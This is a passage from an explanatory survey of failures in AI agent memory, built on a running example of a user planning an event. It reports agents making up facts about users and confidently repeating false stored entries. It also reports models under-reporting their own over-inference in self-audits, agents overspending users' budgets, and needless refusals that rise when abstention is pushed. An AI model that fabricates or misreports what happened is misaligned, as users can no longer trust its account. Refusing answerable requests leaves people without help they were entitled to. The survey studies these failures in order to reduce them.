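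They also edited 130 passages that named the exact disease. In one version they replaced the disease's name with that of its disease family, and in the other they deleted every sentence that mentioned the disease. Models abstained 17.4 points less often when the passage included the family name. The questions were the same in both versions, so the family name must have caused the difference.

These are small, old models, so the size of the effect may not carry over to current ones. But the test was easier than Mara's question in one way, because the models had learned about drugs in training, which helped them pick the right disease from a list. When Rayeed and colleagues removed the list, no model gave the exact disease from a passage that named only its family. An agent has learned nothing in training about Mara's choice, and if her record mentions three caterers, a guess has about a one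 in three chance of being right.

Conversational memory shows a similar effect. In *MEMGUARD*, Ha, Kim and colleagues (2026) describe a memory system that stores facts, events and routines separately. When they let it retrieve more entries per question, its average accuracy rose, but it became worse at abstaining on questions the conversations could not answer. They attribute this to weakly related entries that discourage abstention. This fits Zhou and colleagues' tests, in which raw-message search was weak only on unanswerable questions.

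### Three facts about a stranger

Models also add unsupported details when nobody has asked them to recall anything. Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026), in *The Personalization Mirage*, gave twelve models three facts about a user and measured how much the models added. For example, the user might be a software engineer who went rock climbing last weekend and whose cat knocked over a coffee.

The researchers used 150 fictional users, each with a profile of fifteen attributes that the models never saw. For each user, the models wrote a dating profile, a weekend itinerary and a letter of recommendation, chose a birthday gift, described the user's home, and said what stressed them most. A separate model, Claude Opus 4.7, then sorted 143,616 claims about the users into four categories. The last column applies the categories to an entry that records only that Mara compared three caterers on price.

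| Category | Meaning | Average share | Example for Mara |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded | Restates what the user revealed | 25.9% | "You compared caterers on price" |
| Reasonable | Goes one common-sense step further | 32.5% | "You were planning to serve food" |
| Stereotype | Applies what is typical of a group to the individual | 10.5% | "As an organiser, you like every detail settled early" |
| Fabricated | Has no basis in the evidence | 31.1% | "You chose Alder Kitchen after a tasting" |

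Sun and colleagues call the last two categories over-inference. Together they made up 41.6% of claims on average, ranging from 35.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 48.7% for Qwen3-8B. A human labelled 400 of the claims without seeing the judge's labels, and the two agreed on whether a claim was over-inference 95% of the time.

The rate depended heavily on the task. It was 57.8% for descriptions of the user's home and 48.2% for letters of recommendation, but 27.0% for gift suggestions. As with Renze's diary, some of these tasks can hardly be completed without inventing something. When the researchers asked the same models to list what they could infer and link each inference to evidence, the judge marked only 0.7 to 4.6% of the inferences as incorrect. The models were therefore much better at separating evidence from guesswork when asked to do so.

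The 41.6% includes hedged guesses, such as that an engineer's flat "probably" has a modern design, and unsupported claims that the hidden profile shows to be true, so it is not a rate of false memories. The finding most relevant to Mara is that 27% of claims were unsupported even for gifts, where a model could have relied on the user's stated hobbies. If she asks for a dessert that suits the event, an agent that has only the entry about prices may add preferences she never expressed.

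### General knowledge in place of a personal fact

Ha and colleagues classify the ways a memory system can end up answering a question that the conversation doesn't settle. Five of their types concern how the system retrieves entries and composes its answer.

| Type of error | Ha and colleagues' example | Equivalent for Mara |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge replaces a missing personal fact | Asked for the user's favourite book, the model names the bestseller *Atomic Habits* | It names the best-known caterer in town |
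| The model does not recognise that it lacks the answer | It states that the user has two siblings | It names a caterer with no identifiable source |
| The model invents a chain of reasoning | Commuting takes the user time, so the user must prefer remote work | She was comparing prices, so she must have chosen the cheapest |
| The model stretches partial evidence | "Managing a chronic condition" becomes taking metformin daily | "Compared Alder Kitchen" becomes "chose Alder Kitchen" |
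| The model treats an entry on the same topic as an answer | From notes about exercise and a check-up, it gives a blood type | From a note about the guest list, it names a caterer |

The first type, which they call "parametric memory intrusion", is especially hard to notice because it produces typical answers. Many people do like *Atomic Habits*, and most guests don't have a nut allergy. Such guesses can score well. Rayeed and colleagues found that, given a list of diseases in the right family, a rule that always picked the one with the most published research beat the language model. The rule used no information about the drug, just as an agent that names the most popular caterer uses none about Mara.

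To see how common these errors were, Ha and colleagues had GPT-5.2 label 300 wrong answers by existing memory systems on LoCoMo. Of the answers where the system should have said it didn't know, they traced 97.7% to the writing stage, where the system had stored something unsupported. The five types in the table therefore account for at most 2.3% of these cases combined, including those where general knowledge replaced a personal fact.

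This figure probably understates errors at the moment of answering. The labelling procedure counted an error as a writing error whenever any stored entry, even a loosely related one, could plausibly have led to the answer. Every retrieved entry is also a stored entry, so this count can include misreadings of accurate entries. If Mara's agent retrieved an accurate note about comparing caterers and answered that one had been chosen, the procedure could easily count that as a writing error. A fairer procedure would first check whether the conversation supports the entry, and count a writing error only if it does not.

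### Telling the model to keep to the record

In *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, Mohammadi (2026) gave models three-part questions along with material that did not cover every part. Mara's question has the same form if the store contains the allergy but not the choice of caterer. Without special instructions, Claude Haiku 4.5 made unsupported claims on 71% of the uncovered parts and Llama 3.1 8B on 90%. Mohammadi then told the models to answer only from the material and to say when it did not cover part of the question. The rate fell to 0% for Haiku and 6% for Llama, but Llama also withheld answers to 7% of the covered parts, up from 1%.

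This was a pilot with 30 cases written by one person, but the drop is too large to dismiss. It seems to conflict with the results of Rayeed and colleagues, who found that an instruction to abstain did not stop the guessing. Their instruction may have failed because it required the model to recognise that a disease name was too broad, which is harder than noticing that a topic is missing. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) found that an instruction to abstain worked when evidence was missing but not when a passage contained a plausible wrong answer.

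The remaining errors in Mohammadi's test were subtler: models answered from the material but overstated it. For example, "Most programmes require 6.5" became a statement that the required score was 6.5. A stricter judge model found added claims of this kind in 17% of Claude's answers to covered parts and 19% of Llama's, even with the instruction. Similarly, if a stored message shows that the agent told Mara that Alder Kitchen "looks like the best fit", an agent could shorten this to "You chose Alder Kitchen" while appearing to follow the record.

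An instruction to use only the record can also be too broad. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) describes a model that abstained in all 147 runs when it was given three true but off-topic passages and told to answer only from them. With no passages and a different instruction, it got 83.7% right overall. When an ordinary search missed the answer to "What team did Kaepernick play for?", the model replied "Not enough information", although it named the right team when it had no passages. The restriction for Mara's agent should therefore cover only what she said, chose or did. Otherwise the agent might refuse to tell her whether satay sauce contains nuts because none of her old sessions mentions it.

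### Tying the answer to evidence

Instructions leave the decision to abstain with the model. Jawaid, Uddin and colleagues (2026), in *REMORA*, designed a memory assistant that is meant to base the decision on the stored evidence. It records conversations with consent and answers spoken questions about them, mainly for people with memory loss, who often can't check an answer against their own recollection. The design works as follows:

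1. Search the records by shared words, by meaning, by links between people and things, and by time or place.
2. If the search finds nothing, or the best score is below a threshold, reply that the memory is not available.
3. Otherwise, have a model write an answer using only the retrieved records, then shorten it.
4. Check that the records support the shortened answer. If they do not, reply that the memory is not available.
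5. Attach a citation to the conversation that the answer came from.

The search needs a threshold because a ranking always puts something first. If Mara asks about a florist she has never discussed, the search will still return its best matches, perhaps the notes on caterers. A threshold can reject these if they score poorly, but it does little to guard against a partial record. The note that she compared caterers is highly relevant to her question about the caterer, so it would pass almost any threshold even though it is incomplete.

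The support check should catch that case. "Mara compared Alder Kitchen with two other caterers" does not entail "Mara chose Alder Kitchen", so the system should reject the answer. The check should run after the shortening step, because Mohammadi's results show how easily shortening an answer makes it claim more. If the check misses the error, Mara can still follow the citation to the session of 12 March and see that it contains no decision.

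Only part of this design exists so far. The prototype has no score threshold and relies on instructing the model to answer from the records or say that the memory is unavailable. Its citations lead to a whole conversation rather than the exact passage. Adding a threshold would also require a change to the scoring. The prototype combines its searches by reciprocal rank fusion, which gives a record $m$ the score

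$$S(m, q) = \sum_{s} \frac{1}{60 + r_s(m)}$$

where $r_s(m)$ is the record's position in the list from search $s$. A record that comes first in one list gets $1/61$ from it, about 0.016, whether it matches the question perfectly or is merely the least bad option. A high total shows that several searches agree, but not that any of them found a good match. A threshold would work better on the original similarity scores or on a reranker's score.

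The support check has to be reliable too, and a model may not be a good judge of its own answers. When Sun and colleagues had models audit their own claims, Qwen3-8B flagged 13.0% as over-inference, while the independent judge flagged 48.7%. Across the twelve models, those that reported the least over-inference tended to commit the most, though twelve models are too few to be sure. Self-audits still helped identify a model's worst responses, so a developer could use them to select answers for a stricter check by another model.

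Jawaid and colleagues prepared a proper test of the design, with 250 questions about 25 conversations, including 70 questions that can't be answered from the conversations. They have not yet reported results for abstention. They explain clearly how to tie answers to evidence, but they don't show how well this works.

### What caution costs

An agent can also refuse when the record does hold the answer. In *What Makes Agent Memory Useful for Reliable Unanswerable Question Handling?*, Tan, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured both sides of this trade-off in agents that answered questions by searching Wikipedia. They used "memory" differently, to mean lessons that an agent draws from earlier tasks, such as when to question a premise. The table gives results for DeepSeek-V3.2 on two test sets, KUQ and UAQFact, with lessons from a method called Expel and with instructions written by people. A reply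 to an unanswerable question is acceptable if it declines or asks for clarification.

| Guidance | KUQ: acceptable replies to unanswerable questions | KUQ: correct answers to answerable questions | UAQFact: acceptable replies | UAQFact: correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.5% | 51.0% | 65.3% | 64.3% |
| Learned lessons | 33.0% | 51.5% | 73.7% | 60.7% |
| Written instructions | 60.7% | 44.7% | 87.0% | 51.2% |
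| Both | 87.5% | 38.0% | 94.8% | 46.2% |

With both kinds of guidance, the agent gave acceptable replies to far more unanswerable questions, but its accuracy on answerable questions fell by 13 points in KUQ and 18 in UAQFact. Tan and colleagues consider the drop consistent with excessive refusal. Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on how much each kind of error matters. Their combined score, which weights accuracy at 0.7 and acceptable replies at 0.3, rose from 41.6 to 52.9 on KUQ but fell from 64.6 to 60.8 on UAQFact.

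A threshold produces the same trade-off. Suppose Mara asks 100 questions about past sessions. The retrieved records contain the answer to 60 of them and only related material for the other 40. A support check scores each draft answer from 0 to 1, and the agent gives the answer only if the score reaches the threshold. Assume that every draft answer is correct if the records contain the answer and invented if they do not. The counts below are made up, and the penalty for a needless refusal is 1.

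| Threshold | Invented answers (of 40) | Needless refusals (of 60) | Total cost if an invention costs 1 | Total cost if an invention costs 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 0 | 40 | 200 |
| 0.4 | 24 | 3 | 27 | 123 |
| 0.6 | 10 | 9 | 19 | 59 |
| 0.8 | 2 | 24 | 26 | 34 |

Raising the threshold from 0.6 to 0.8 prevents eight inventions and causes fifteen extra refusals. If both errors are equally bad, 0.6 is the best of these settings. If an invention is more than about 1.9 times as bad as a refusal ($15/8$), 0.8 is better. Kalai and colleagues make the same kind of argument about test scores.

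The agent can require stronger evidence before answering some questions than others. If it wrongly tells Mara that it can't find the caterer's name, she can look through her emails, but if it invents an assurance that no guest has an allergy, someone could end up in hospital. Answers about allergies should therefore face a higher threshold. Declining to answer could also do harm if the record does mention an allergy, but "I can't find anything about allergies, so please check with your guests" at least prompts her to ask.

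Moving the threshold reduces one error only by increasing the other. To reduce both, the agent needs a better check or more evidence, and a partial record often indicates where to find that evidence. Rayeed and colleagues tried this with diseases by looking up the members of a disease family in a medical classification. The list contained the right disease 98.5% of the time when they supplied the correct family. But a model identified the family correctly from the text only 30.0% of the time, and the whole process recovered the exact disease in 26.8% of cases.

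Mara's agent has an easier search, because the entry about comparing caterers gives a date. If the software kept the transcript, the agent can open the session of 12 March and read on until it reaches "Great, let's go with them." If the software kept only the summary, the agent should name the three caterers and say that the summary leaves out the choice, so Mara can ask them which one has her booking.

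## When the stored record is itself false

Checking an answer against the memory store helps only if the store is right. Suppose that in April Mara asks her agent to draft the invitations. The model has no information about the guests, but it writes, "Since you told me nobody has any allergies, I've left out the question about dietary needs." Mara is focused on the wording and doesn't correct the claim. After the session, the memory software reads the transcript and stores the entry "None of the guests has an allergy." When she asks in June what she said about the guests, the agent retrieves that entry and repeats it.

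The agent's statement in April was fabricated recall. In June, like Michaelian's diary reader, it faithfully repeats a false record. This error is harder for Mara to catch. A support check like the one Jawaid and colleagues proposed would pass the June answer because it matches the entry. A citation would lead her to a real session containing those words, and she would find the mistake only if she noticed that the agent had written them.

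### Errors at each stage

Most tests of memory systems mark only the final answer, so they can't show whether a wrong answer came from storing something false, failing to update an old entry, or misreading a correct one. *HaluMem* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tests extraction, updating and question answering separately. It uses long, generated conversations between an assistant and 20 fictional users, with about 15,000 pieces of information labelled. Of these, 3,122 update something the user said earlier. Another 2,648 are false details, included as traps, that the assistant mentions and the user never confirms.

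In one of their examples, the assistant says it remembers the user mentioning the support of two friends, Linda and Mark. The user thanks the assistant and talks about Linda and Joseph, but the system stores the name Mark. Mara's false entry came about the same way, except that this user gave the system the right name.

The table gives results for the shorter version of the test, which has about 160,000 tokens of conversation per user. Zep has no extraction scores because researchers cannot list what it stored from a session.

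| System | Facts stored | Traps stored | Updates correct | Updates missed | Answers correct | Answers wrong or invented | Answers missing information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MemOS | 74.1% | 55.1% | 62.1% | 37.5% | 67.2% | 15.2% | 17.6% |
| Mem0 | 42.9% | 43.2% | 25.5% | 74.0% | 53.0% | 19.2% | 27.8% |
| Supermemory | 41.5% | 48.2% | 16.4% | 82.5% | 54.1% | 22.2% | 23.7% |
| Memobase | 14.6% | 19.2% | 5.2% | 94.3% | 35.3% | 30.0% | 34.7% |
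| Zep | – | – | 47.3% | 52.3% | 55.5% | 21.9% | 22.6% |

Mem0 and Supermemory were slightly more likely to store a trap than a real fact. Memobase stored few traps, but it also missed most of the real facts. It saved about 17,000 entries, slightly more than Mem0, but their accuracy score was only 32%.

Failed updates were nearly always omissions. Fewer than 2% of updates were wrong or invented, although Chen and colleagues warn that few facts reached the updating step. A missed update can still leave a false record, even though nothing was invented. If Mara switches to another caterer in April and the software doesn't register the change, "Mara chose Alder Kitchen" stays in the store and misleads her in June.

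If the store contains both Mara's allergy entry from March and the false one from April, the model may receive two conflicting entries. The answering prompts that Chen and colleagues took from these products all include an instruction to use the most recent entry. That rule is sensible when a user's circumstances have changed, but here it would favour the invented entry.

### Do early errors reach the answer?

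Chen and colleagues conclude that errors in storing and updating carry forward into answers. They base this on a comparison of systems in which MemOS stored the most facts and answered best, while Memobase stored the fewest and answered worst. The longer version of the test, which adds irrelevant conversation until each history reaches about a million tokens, shows more clearly which errors carry forward. In that version, Mem0 stored only 3.2% of the facts, and its correct answers fell from 53.0% to 28.1%. Answers with missing information roughly doubled, to 54.6%, but wrong or invented answers fell slightly, to 17.3%.

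In that case, mostly gaps carried forward. The results are much weaker evidence about false entries, since MemOS stored the most traps and still gave the fewest wrong answers. Results from newer systems are also mixed. *MemReader* (2026) reports a system that stored 96.6% of the facts in the shorter test and made 94.6% of the updates correctly, yet MemOS gave more accurate answers. *TRUSTMEM* (2026), which came out two months later, reports that a system that checks every change to its memory made only 46.8% of updates correctly.

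*MemDoctor* (2026) introduced errors into the memory of an agent based on Qwen3-VL-30B, an open model, and compared its answers with those from an unaltered memory. Distorting an entry raised the rate of wrong answers from 2% to 45%, and 97% of the wrong answers quoted the distorted entry. Leaving an entry out had a smaller effect, raising the rate from 3% to 28%.

Ordinary memory stores probably contain fewer errors than these tests suggest. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,050 memories that ChatGPT had saved about people who donated their chat histories. A judge model classified 77% as restating or paraphrasing something in the user's history and 14% as following logically from it. It rated another 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported, partly because it had no access to files that users had uploaded. In one case, a person asked for "bands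 like Nirvana", and ChatGPT saved "User likes Nirvana."

The judge could also see earlier memories, so one false entry might have counted as support for the next. But this made little difference. The average rating was 4.25 out of 5 with the full history and 4.11 with only the user's messages from the same conversation. Users had explicitly asked for only 4% of these memories, which is more worrying for someone like Mara because she is unlikely to check an entry she doesn't know exists.

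### Lessons from a misread failure

Agents that carry out tasks also write entries about their own work. Suppose Mara's agent tries to book Alder Kitchen and the booking page times out. If the agent writes "Alder Kitchen is fully booked", every later session will start from that false diagnosis.

Dixit and colleagues studied this problem in Reflexion, a method in which an agent that fails a task writes a lesson for itself and reads it before trying again. They analysed existing logs of GPT-3.5 attempting household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation. In 50 of the 134 environments, the agent failed at least once and wrote a lesson. Dixit and colleagues then measured how often it repeated itself:

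$$\text{RRR} = \frac{\text{lessons after the first that nearly copy an earlier one}}{\text{all lessons after the first}}$$

Two lessons counted as near copies if their text was at least 85% similar, and an environment counted as "frozen" if the rate of near copies was 0.5 or more. Sixteen environments were frozen, and none of the 121 lessons the agent wrote in them named the object the task was about. In one environment, the task was to cool a mug and put it in the coffee machine. All 14 lessons were about a tomato and a microwave, although the simulation restated the correct task at the start of every trial.

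This measure is crude, because a lesson can leave out the object without being false, or name it and still be wrong about why the agent failed. To see whether the lessons did harm, Dixit and colleagues reran the 16 environments and wiped the agent's memory before each trial. On the first trial, the agent solved two environments that had previously taken it seven and eight trials. It didn't solve the other 14 within the ten-trial limit.

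The paper's figures for the original runs conflict, so the overall effect of memory is hard to judge. One column lists how many trials the agent needed in each environment with the faulty lessons, and 12 of the 16 environments took ten or fewer. But according to the summary below it, the agent solved none within ten trials. If the column is right, the agent did better with the faulty lessons than with no memory in most of these environments. The two cases in which wiping memory helped are therefore better evidence than the total.

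Dixit and colleagues also replaced the agent's self-diagnosis with failures taken from the log. A simple program found actions that had produced the reply "Nothing happens" and actions that the agent kept repeating, and listed them in the prompt for the next lesson. The share of lessons that named the right object rose from 0% to 86%, and the average repetition rate fell from 0.64 to 0.10. But the new prompt also restated the task, which could by itself explain much of the improvement in naming the right object. Even with better lessons, the agent solved only 3 of the 16 environments, one more than with no memory.

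GPT-4o-mini, a later but also old model, named the right object in all 142 of its lessons without this help, so confusing mugs with tomatoes may be a weakness of GPT-3.5 more than of agents in general. GPT-4o-mini still solved only two environments, so remembering the task correctly was not enough to complete it. The more lasting finding is that problems were frozen less often when feedback was specific. In coding tasks, where a failed test shows which check went wrong, 17% of the problems that needed lessons were frozen. In three other kinds of task, where the agent learned only that it had failed, the figure was between 32% and 82%, perhaps because an agent that has to guess why it failed can store the guess as a fact.

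### How a hedge gets lost

Software can also make an entry false by stating something more firmly than the user did. In March Mara might have said, "I don't think anyone else has allergies, but I'll check." If the software stores "No other guests have allergies", a model that reads this in June cannot tell that she was unsure.

In *Manufactured Confidence*, Kwon (2026) compared two products that rewrite conversations into facts, Mem0 and LangMem, with a store that keeps each turn verbatim. One test message was a complaint about a broken coffee machine, with an added remark that a colleague, Alice, "made admin last Friday", meaning she now had administrator access to a system. Mem0 stored "Alice was promoted to admin around June 19, 2026", and LangMem stored "Alice was promoted to admin last week." The message had five versions, and both products turned all of them into plain statements of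 fact.

This is weaker evidence about hedges than Kwon suggests, because none of the five messages contains a hedge. Each asserts, in a casual tone, that Alice is an administrator. The products removed the chatty setting and any sign of who was speaking. The test also unfairly favored the verbatim store. Kwon counted an entry as laundered only if it lacked an attribution such as "said" or "user:", and the verbatim store puts the speaker's label in front of every message, so none of its entries could count as laundered.

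A smaller test on Zep did use real hedges, and the result depended on the wording. When the message said that someone was "probably" an admin, Zep did not store this as a plain fact for any of 12 people. When the message began "rumor has it", Zep stored the rumour as a plain fact for 11 of the 12. When the message attributed the claim to somebody, Zep dropped the attribution every time. Zep also kept the original messages, but it stored the firmer versions alongside them.

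Kwon also found that the hedge is lost when a language model rewrites a sentence, not when the sentence is converted into a vector for searching. A simple classifier could tell hedged sentences from confident ones perfectly by their vectors. A search by meaning largely ignores the difference, though, because "Alice is probably an admin" is about as close to the confident statement as a confident paraphrase is.

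Better instructions can prevent much of it. Kwon's default prompt asked a model to extract "durable facts" as short standalone statements, which leave little room to express doubt. A second prompt told the model to keep any hedge or attribution. The model still recorded the information in all five test cases, and an agent that used the new entries to control access wrongly granted access 10% of the time instead of 45%. The model still recorded users' confident claims as confident, so the second prompt did not simply make every entry vague.

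An entry that was accurate when stored can become false later. In other sessions Kwon wrote, Alice had been an administrator but later lost the role. Both products corrected their entries if the same session mentioned the change, and kept the old fact if it didn't. Software can't record a change that is missing from its input, but it can record when somebody made the statement. Mem0's entry contains a date, so a reader can at least see how old it is, while LangMem's contains the phrase "last week", which will also be wrong by September.

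### Hundreds of updates

In *Evaluating Memory Structure in LLM Agents*, Shutova, Olenina and colleagues (2026) found that agents rarely add spurious entries in normal use but do so more often over hundreds of consecutive updates. In one group of tasks, an agent read a long series of messages about shared expenses and had to work out who owed whom. One agent recorded that Alice had paid 15 euros for Bob's sandwich, though the word "sandwich" appears nowhere in the test. It also entered the same 18 euros twice, as "drinks" and as "beers at the pub", and merged two separate museum payments into one.

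The agent handled the great majority of messages correctly. But if each update has a small, independent chance $p$ of adding a false entry, the chance of at least one after $n$ updates is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If each update has a probability $p$ of 0.5% of introducing an error, a figure invented for illustration, the chance of at least one error is about 5% after 10 updates and 78% after 300. A single false payment usually makes the final settlement wrong. Without advice on how to organise its notes, the best agent got only 16% of settlements right.

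This calculation treats each update as independent, but errors can also compound when an update rewrites existing memories. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, had GPT-5.4 distil and repeatedly revise lessons from correct solutions to visual puzzles. On 33 puzzles that the model could solve without memory, its average accuracy fell from 58.5% to 38.5% after ten rounds of revision.

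They then processed the same material in the same order while restricting what each update could do.

| What an update could do | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Rewrite existing entries | 43.2% |
| Add entries, with the old ones in view | 50.0% |
| Add and delete entries, but not edit them | 64.0% |
| Add entries, with the old ones hidden | 70.0% |
| No lessons: keep the raw attempts | 76.6% |

These entries are advice about puzzles rather than memories of events, and advice can be unhelpful without being false. But the material was the same in every row, so the differences come from how the software updated the store. If a model rewrites a summary of Mara's plans after every session, the summary could be damaged in the same way.

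### Keeping the evidence

The simplest protection is to keep the verbatim transcript, whatever else the software extracts from it. This would not have stopped Mara's agent from inventing something in April, but it would have recorded that the agent said it and that she never replied. The software can also use the transcript to rebuild a damaged summary.

A transcript is of little use if nobody can tell which part of it an entry came from. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of ways to trace what agents do, recommends that every entry carry its source, time, author, supporting evidence and history of changes. For two of Mara's entries, part of that information might look like this:

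| | March entry | April entry |
|---|---|---|
| Text | "One guest has a nut allergy" | "None of the guests has an allergy" |
| Who said it | Mara | The agent; Mara did not confirm it |
| Evidence | Her message of 12 March | The agent's message about the invitations |
| Kind of entry | Fact stated by the user | Claim by the agent about the user |
| Later changes | None | None |

The software could now refuse to store as fact any claim about the user that only the agent has made. It could also prefer the March entry over the newer one. *Mitigating Provenance-Role Collapse in Long-Term Agents via Typed Memory Representation* (2026) describes a similar system that keeps the source and type of each entry visible. It outperformed existing memory systems on LoCoMo and BEAM-100K.

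When Kwon gave five models the false claim that Alice was an administrator, naming a user as its source made no difference for four of them. The software should therefore use an entry's source to decide what to store and retrieve, not just print it next to the entry.

A link to evidence does not guarantee that the evidence is sufficient. *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) reports that a wider search of the history found support for nearly 60% of entries whose own citations did not support them, so deleting every poorly cited entry would discard many good ones. A false entry can also have genuine citations, because a model can combine true facts into a false one. For example, it might combine "One guest has a nut allergy" and "Mara's sister is a guest" into "Mara's sister has a nut allergy".

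A model can check entries before the software stores them, but this works only moderately well. *ConsistencyGate* (Zhang and Li, 2026) had a model score each proposed fact five times on how well the available context supported it, and stored the fact only if the average was at least 0.7. Half of the proposed facts were deliberately false. In two tests built on long conversations, the check reduced the share of stored facts that were false from 50% to 34% and 37%. It also rejected 42% of the true facts in the first test and 7% in the second.

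The software running an agent logs each action and the response, so it usually has a better source for the agent's own actions than the agent's account. It can store "12 March, 15:40: booking request sent, page timed out" instead of "Alder Kitchen is fully booked." The log doesn't show why the page failed, and the agent may still guess wrongly when it reads the entry. But the agent starts the next session with a record of what happened and can try the booking again.

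## Facts that are retrieved but not used

An agent can have an accurate entry in its context window and still fail to use it. Suppose the store contains "One guest has a nut allergy", and Mara asks her agent to order a cake for the event. The software retrieves the entry into the prompt, but the agent orders an almond cake. If Mara then asks whether any of the guests has an allergy, the agent correctly answers that one is allergic to nuts. It has said nothing false about the past, so checking its statements against the record would not catch the mistake.

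### What it means not to use a fact

A fact is retrieved but unused if it is in the context window, it should change the answer, and the agent answers as it would have done without it. As with fabricated recall, one can test this by changing what the model reads, here by removing the entry, and comparing how often each result appears:

$$U = P(\text{nut-free cake} \mid \text{request and entry}) - P(\text{nut-free cake} \mid \text{request alone})$$

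Suppose the agent orders a nut-free cake 70% of the time without the entry. If it still does so 70% of the time with the entry, $U$ is zero. The agent is ignoring the allergy, even though most of its orders are nut-free. *Diagnosing Retrieval vs. Utilization Bottlenecks in LLM Agent Memory* (2026) uses a simpler version of this comparison, in which a judge model compares one answer written with memory to one written without it.

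*Delivered, Not Used* (Xu, Li and Xu, 2026) analyzed recordings of 8,000 attempts at software-repair tasks by agents with memory systems. For each entry an agent received, a judge model assessed whether it was relevant, whether the agent could already see the same information, and whether any later action depended on a specific detail from it. Most entries were irrelevant, and agents did not use between 51% and 80% of the relevant ones, depending on the memory system. The agents solved about 73% of the tasks with or without memory.

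In two of the three memory systems, only about half of those unused entries contained anything new to the agent. An agent that has just read a file can ignore a memory of its contents without harm, so many of these cases were not failures. This is why the definition requires that the fact should change the answer. Routinely ignoring memory is still unsafe, because of the 714 entries that agents acted on, 421 helped and 16 did harm, while the rest had no effect or an unclear one.

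### Four forms

*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) points out that an agent may overlook a retrieved record, misinterpret it or misapply it. An agent may also read it correctly and follow something else. Mara's cake could go wrong in any of these ways:

| Form | What is in the context window | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| False denial | "One guest has a nut allergy" | Says it has no record of any allergies |
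| Failure to understand | Mara's message that Theo "ended up in hospital after the satay" | Orders an almond cake without realising that the message implies an allergy |
| Failure to apply | "One guest has a nut allergy" | States the allergy when asked, but orders an almond cake |
| Preference for another source | The allergy entry, and an older note that the guests "eat everything" | Follows the older note |

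A model can fail to apply a fact within a single conversation, with no memory store involved. In *Constraint Adherence in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* (2026), models developed ideas from a brief over several turns. At the end, they could restate the brief with 97.3% accuracy, even in conversations where their ideas had broken its constraints. An agent can also apply a fact too loosely. In an example from *MemSyco-Bench* (2026), the user finds cooking for a date overwhelming, and the agent avoids proposing a home-cooked meal but suggests a cooking class.

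*SEAM* (2026) reports agents disregarding a fact more openly. The agents made bookings on websites for users who had stated a budget. In two sets of runs, they exceeded the budget 61.0% and 38.5% of the time, and in about 62% of those cases the agent stated the limit in its final message. One agent reported booking a £120 climbing course and noted that only £105 of credit was available. The researchers suspect that agents often treated a budget as negotiable, in which case they understood the fact but gave it little weight. An agent should not treat an allergy as negotiable, so it needs to tell which facts are negotiable.

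### Knowing and acting, tested separately

Feng, Ma and Chersoni (2026), in *Know It, Act on It*, tested recall and use of the same facts. They gave 50 fictional users 20 preferences each, counting allergies and other health needs as preferences, and embedded these in conversation histories of about 30,000 tokens. For a user with hay fever, the "Know" question was "Do I have any seasonal allergies?" The "Act" request asked for a picnic location and packing list, without mentioning pollen. They ran the question and the request in separate sessions so that neither could give the model a hint for the other. To pass the Act test, a reply had to take better account of the preference than the same model's reply without memory, which comes close to the counterfactual definition.

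Feng and colleagues then calculated a utilization rate, the share of preferences passing the Know test that also passed the Act test. The table shows six of the sixteen systems. The rates in the last column are averages over three ways the user revealed the preference.

| System | Passed the Know test, when the user had stated the preference outright | Utilization rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, whole history | 83.7% | 16.3% |
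| GPT-4o, whole history | 99.0% | 32.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash, whole history | 99.5% | 57.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, whole history | 99.3% | About two-thirds |
| GPT-4o-mini with keyword search | 86.7% | 17.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini with Mem0 | 97.7% | 54.6% |

When GPT-4o-mini read the whole history, every preference was in its context window, but it acted on only about one in six of those it could recall. The same model did more than three times as well when Mem0 gave it short extracted facts. How the software presents a fact can therefore matter as much as whether it provides the fact at all. Keyword search hardly helped, probably because a request for a picnic shares few words with an earlier message about sneezing.

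Health and medical preferences had the lowest utilization rates of the five types tested. Feng and colleagues suggest that these take more reasoning to apply, since an agent has to work out, for example, that pollen matters to a picnic. The scoring may also lower the rates, because a model with no memory may already advise people to check for allergies, and a reply with memory that gives the same advice would not be scored as better. Even so, the result suggests that an agent could fail to use stored health information about Mara's guest.

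### Sorting 722 failures

Feng and colleagues examined all 722 cases in which GPT-4o-mini with Mem0 passed the Know test but failed the Act test. They repeated each Act request and gave the model the original conversation excerpt directly. If the model now passed, they called the original error a retrieval failure. If it still failed, they gave it a plain statement, such as "This user has a pollen allergy". They called the error a comprehension failure if the model then passed, and an application failure if it failed again.

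| How the user had revealed the preference | Retrieval | Comprehension | Application |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated it outright (273 cases) | 48.7% | 34.8% | 16.5% |
| Mentioned it in passing during another task (168 cases) | 11.3% | 69.6% | 19.0% |
| Left it to be inferred from behaviour (281 cases) | 24.9% | 60.9% | 14.2% |
| All three together (722 cases) | 30.7% | 53.0% | 16.2% |

On this evidence, nearly a third of the cases were failures to retrieve the fact rather than failures to use it. The search found the hay fever when the user asked about allergies but missed it when the user asked about a picnic, just as a search for desserts could miss Mara's allergy entry.

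The comprehension figure is less reliable because this test supplied the raw conversation, whereas Mem0 normally supplies extracted facts. In all 722 cases, the system had already answered correctly when asked directly about the preference. A model that can't infer a pollen allergy from an email about sneezing may have understood the allergy from Mem0's extracted facts, and may have originally failed for another reason. The application figure is easier to interpret. In about 117 cases, GPT-4o-mini was given a one-line statement of the preference and still didn't act on it.

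That model dates from 2024, and even small models can do much better under easier conditions. In *What Survives When Activation Steering Is Used as Memory* (2026), two small models received requests that called for a particular fact. When the fact was in the context window, they used it cleanly in 96% and 98% of replies. Since models can use what they read, their failures in harder cases need another explanation, such as a less obvious link between the fact and the request or competition from other text.

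### Two refund amounts

Facts that change create this kind of competition. Mishra and Mishra (2026), in *When Does Memory Help?*, tested agents that had to act on information from earlier sessions. For example, a customer and the agent might agree on a partial refund in one session and revise the amount in another. In a later session, the agent had to issue the refund and could learn the amount only from memory. The researchers checked for the right value in the commands the agent executed, rather than in what it said.

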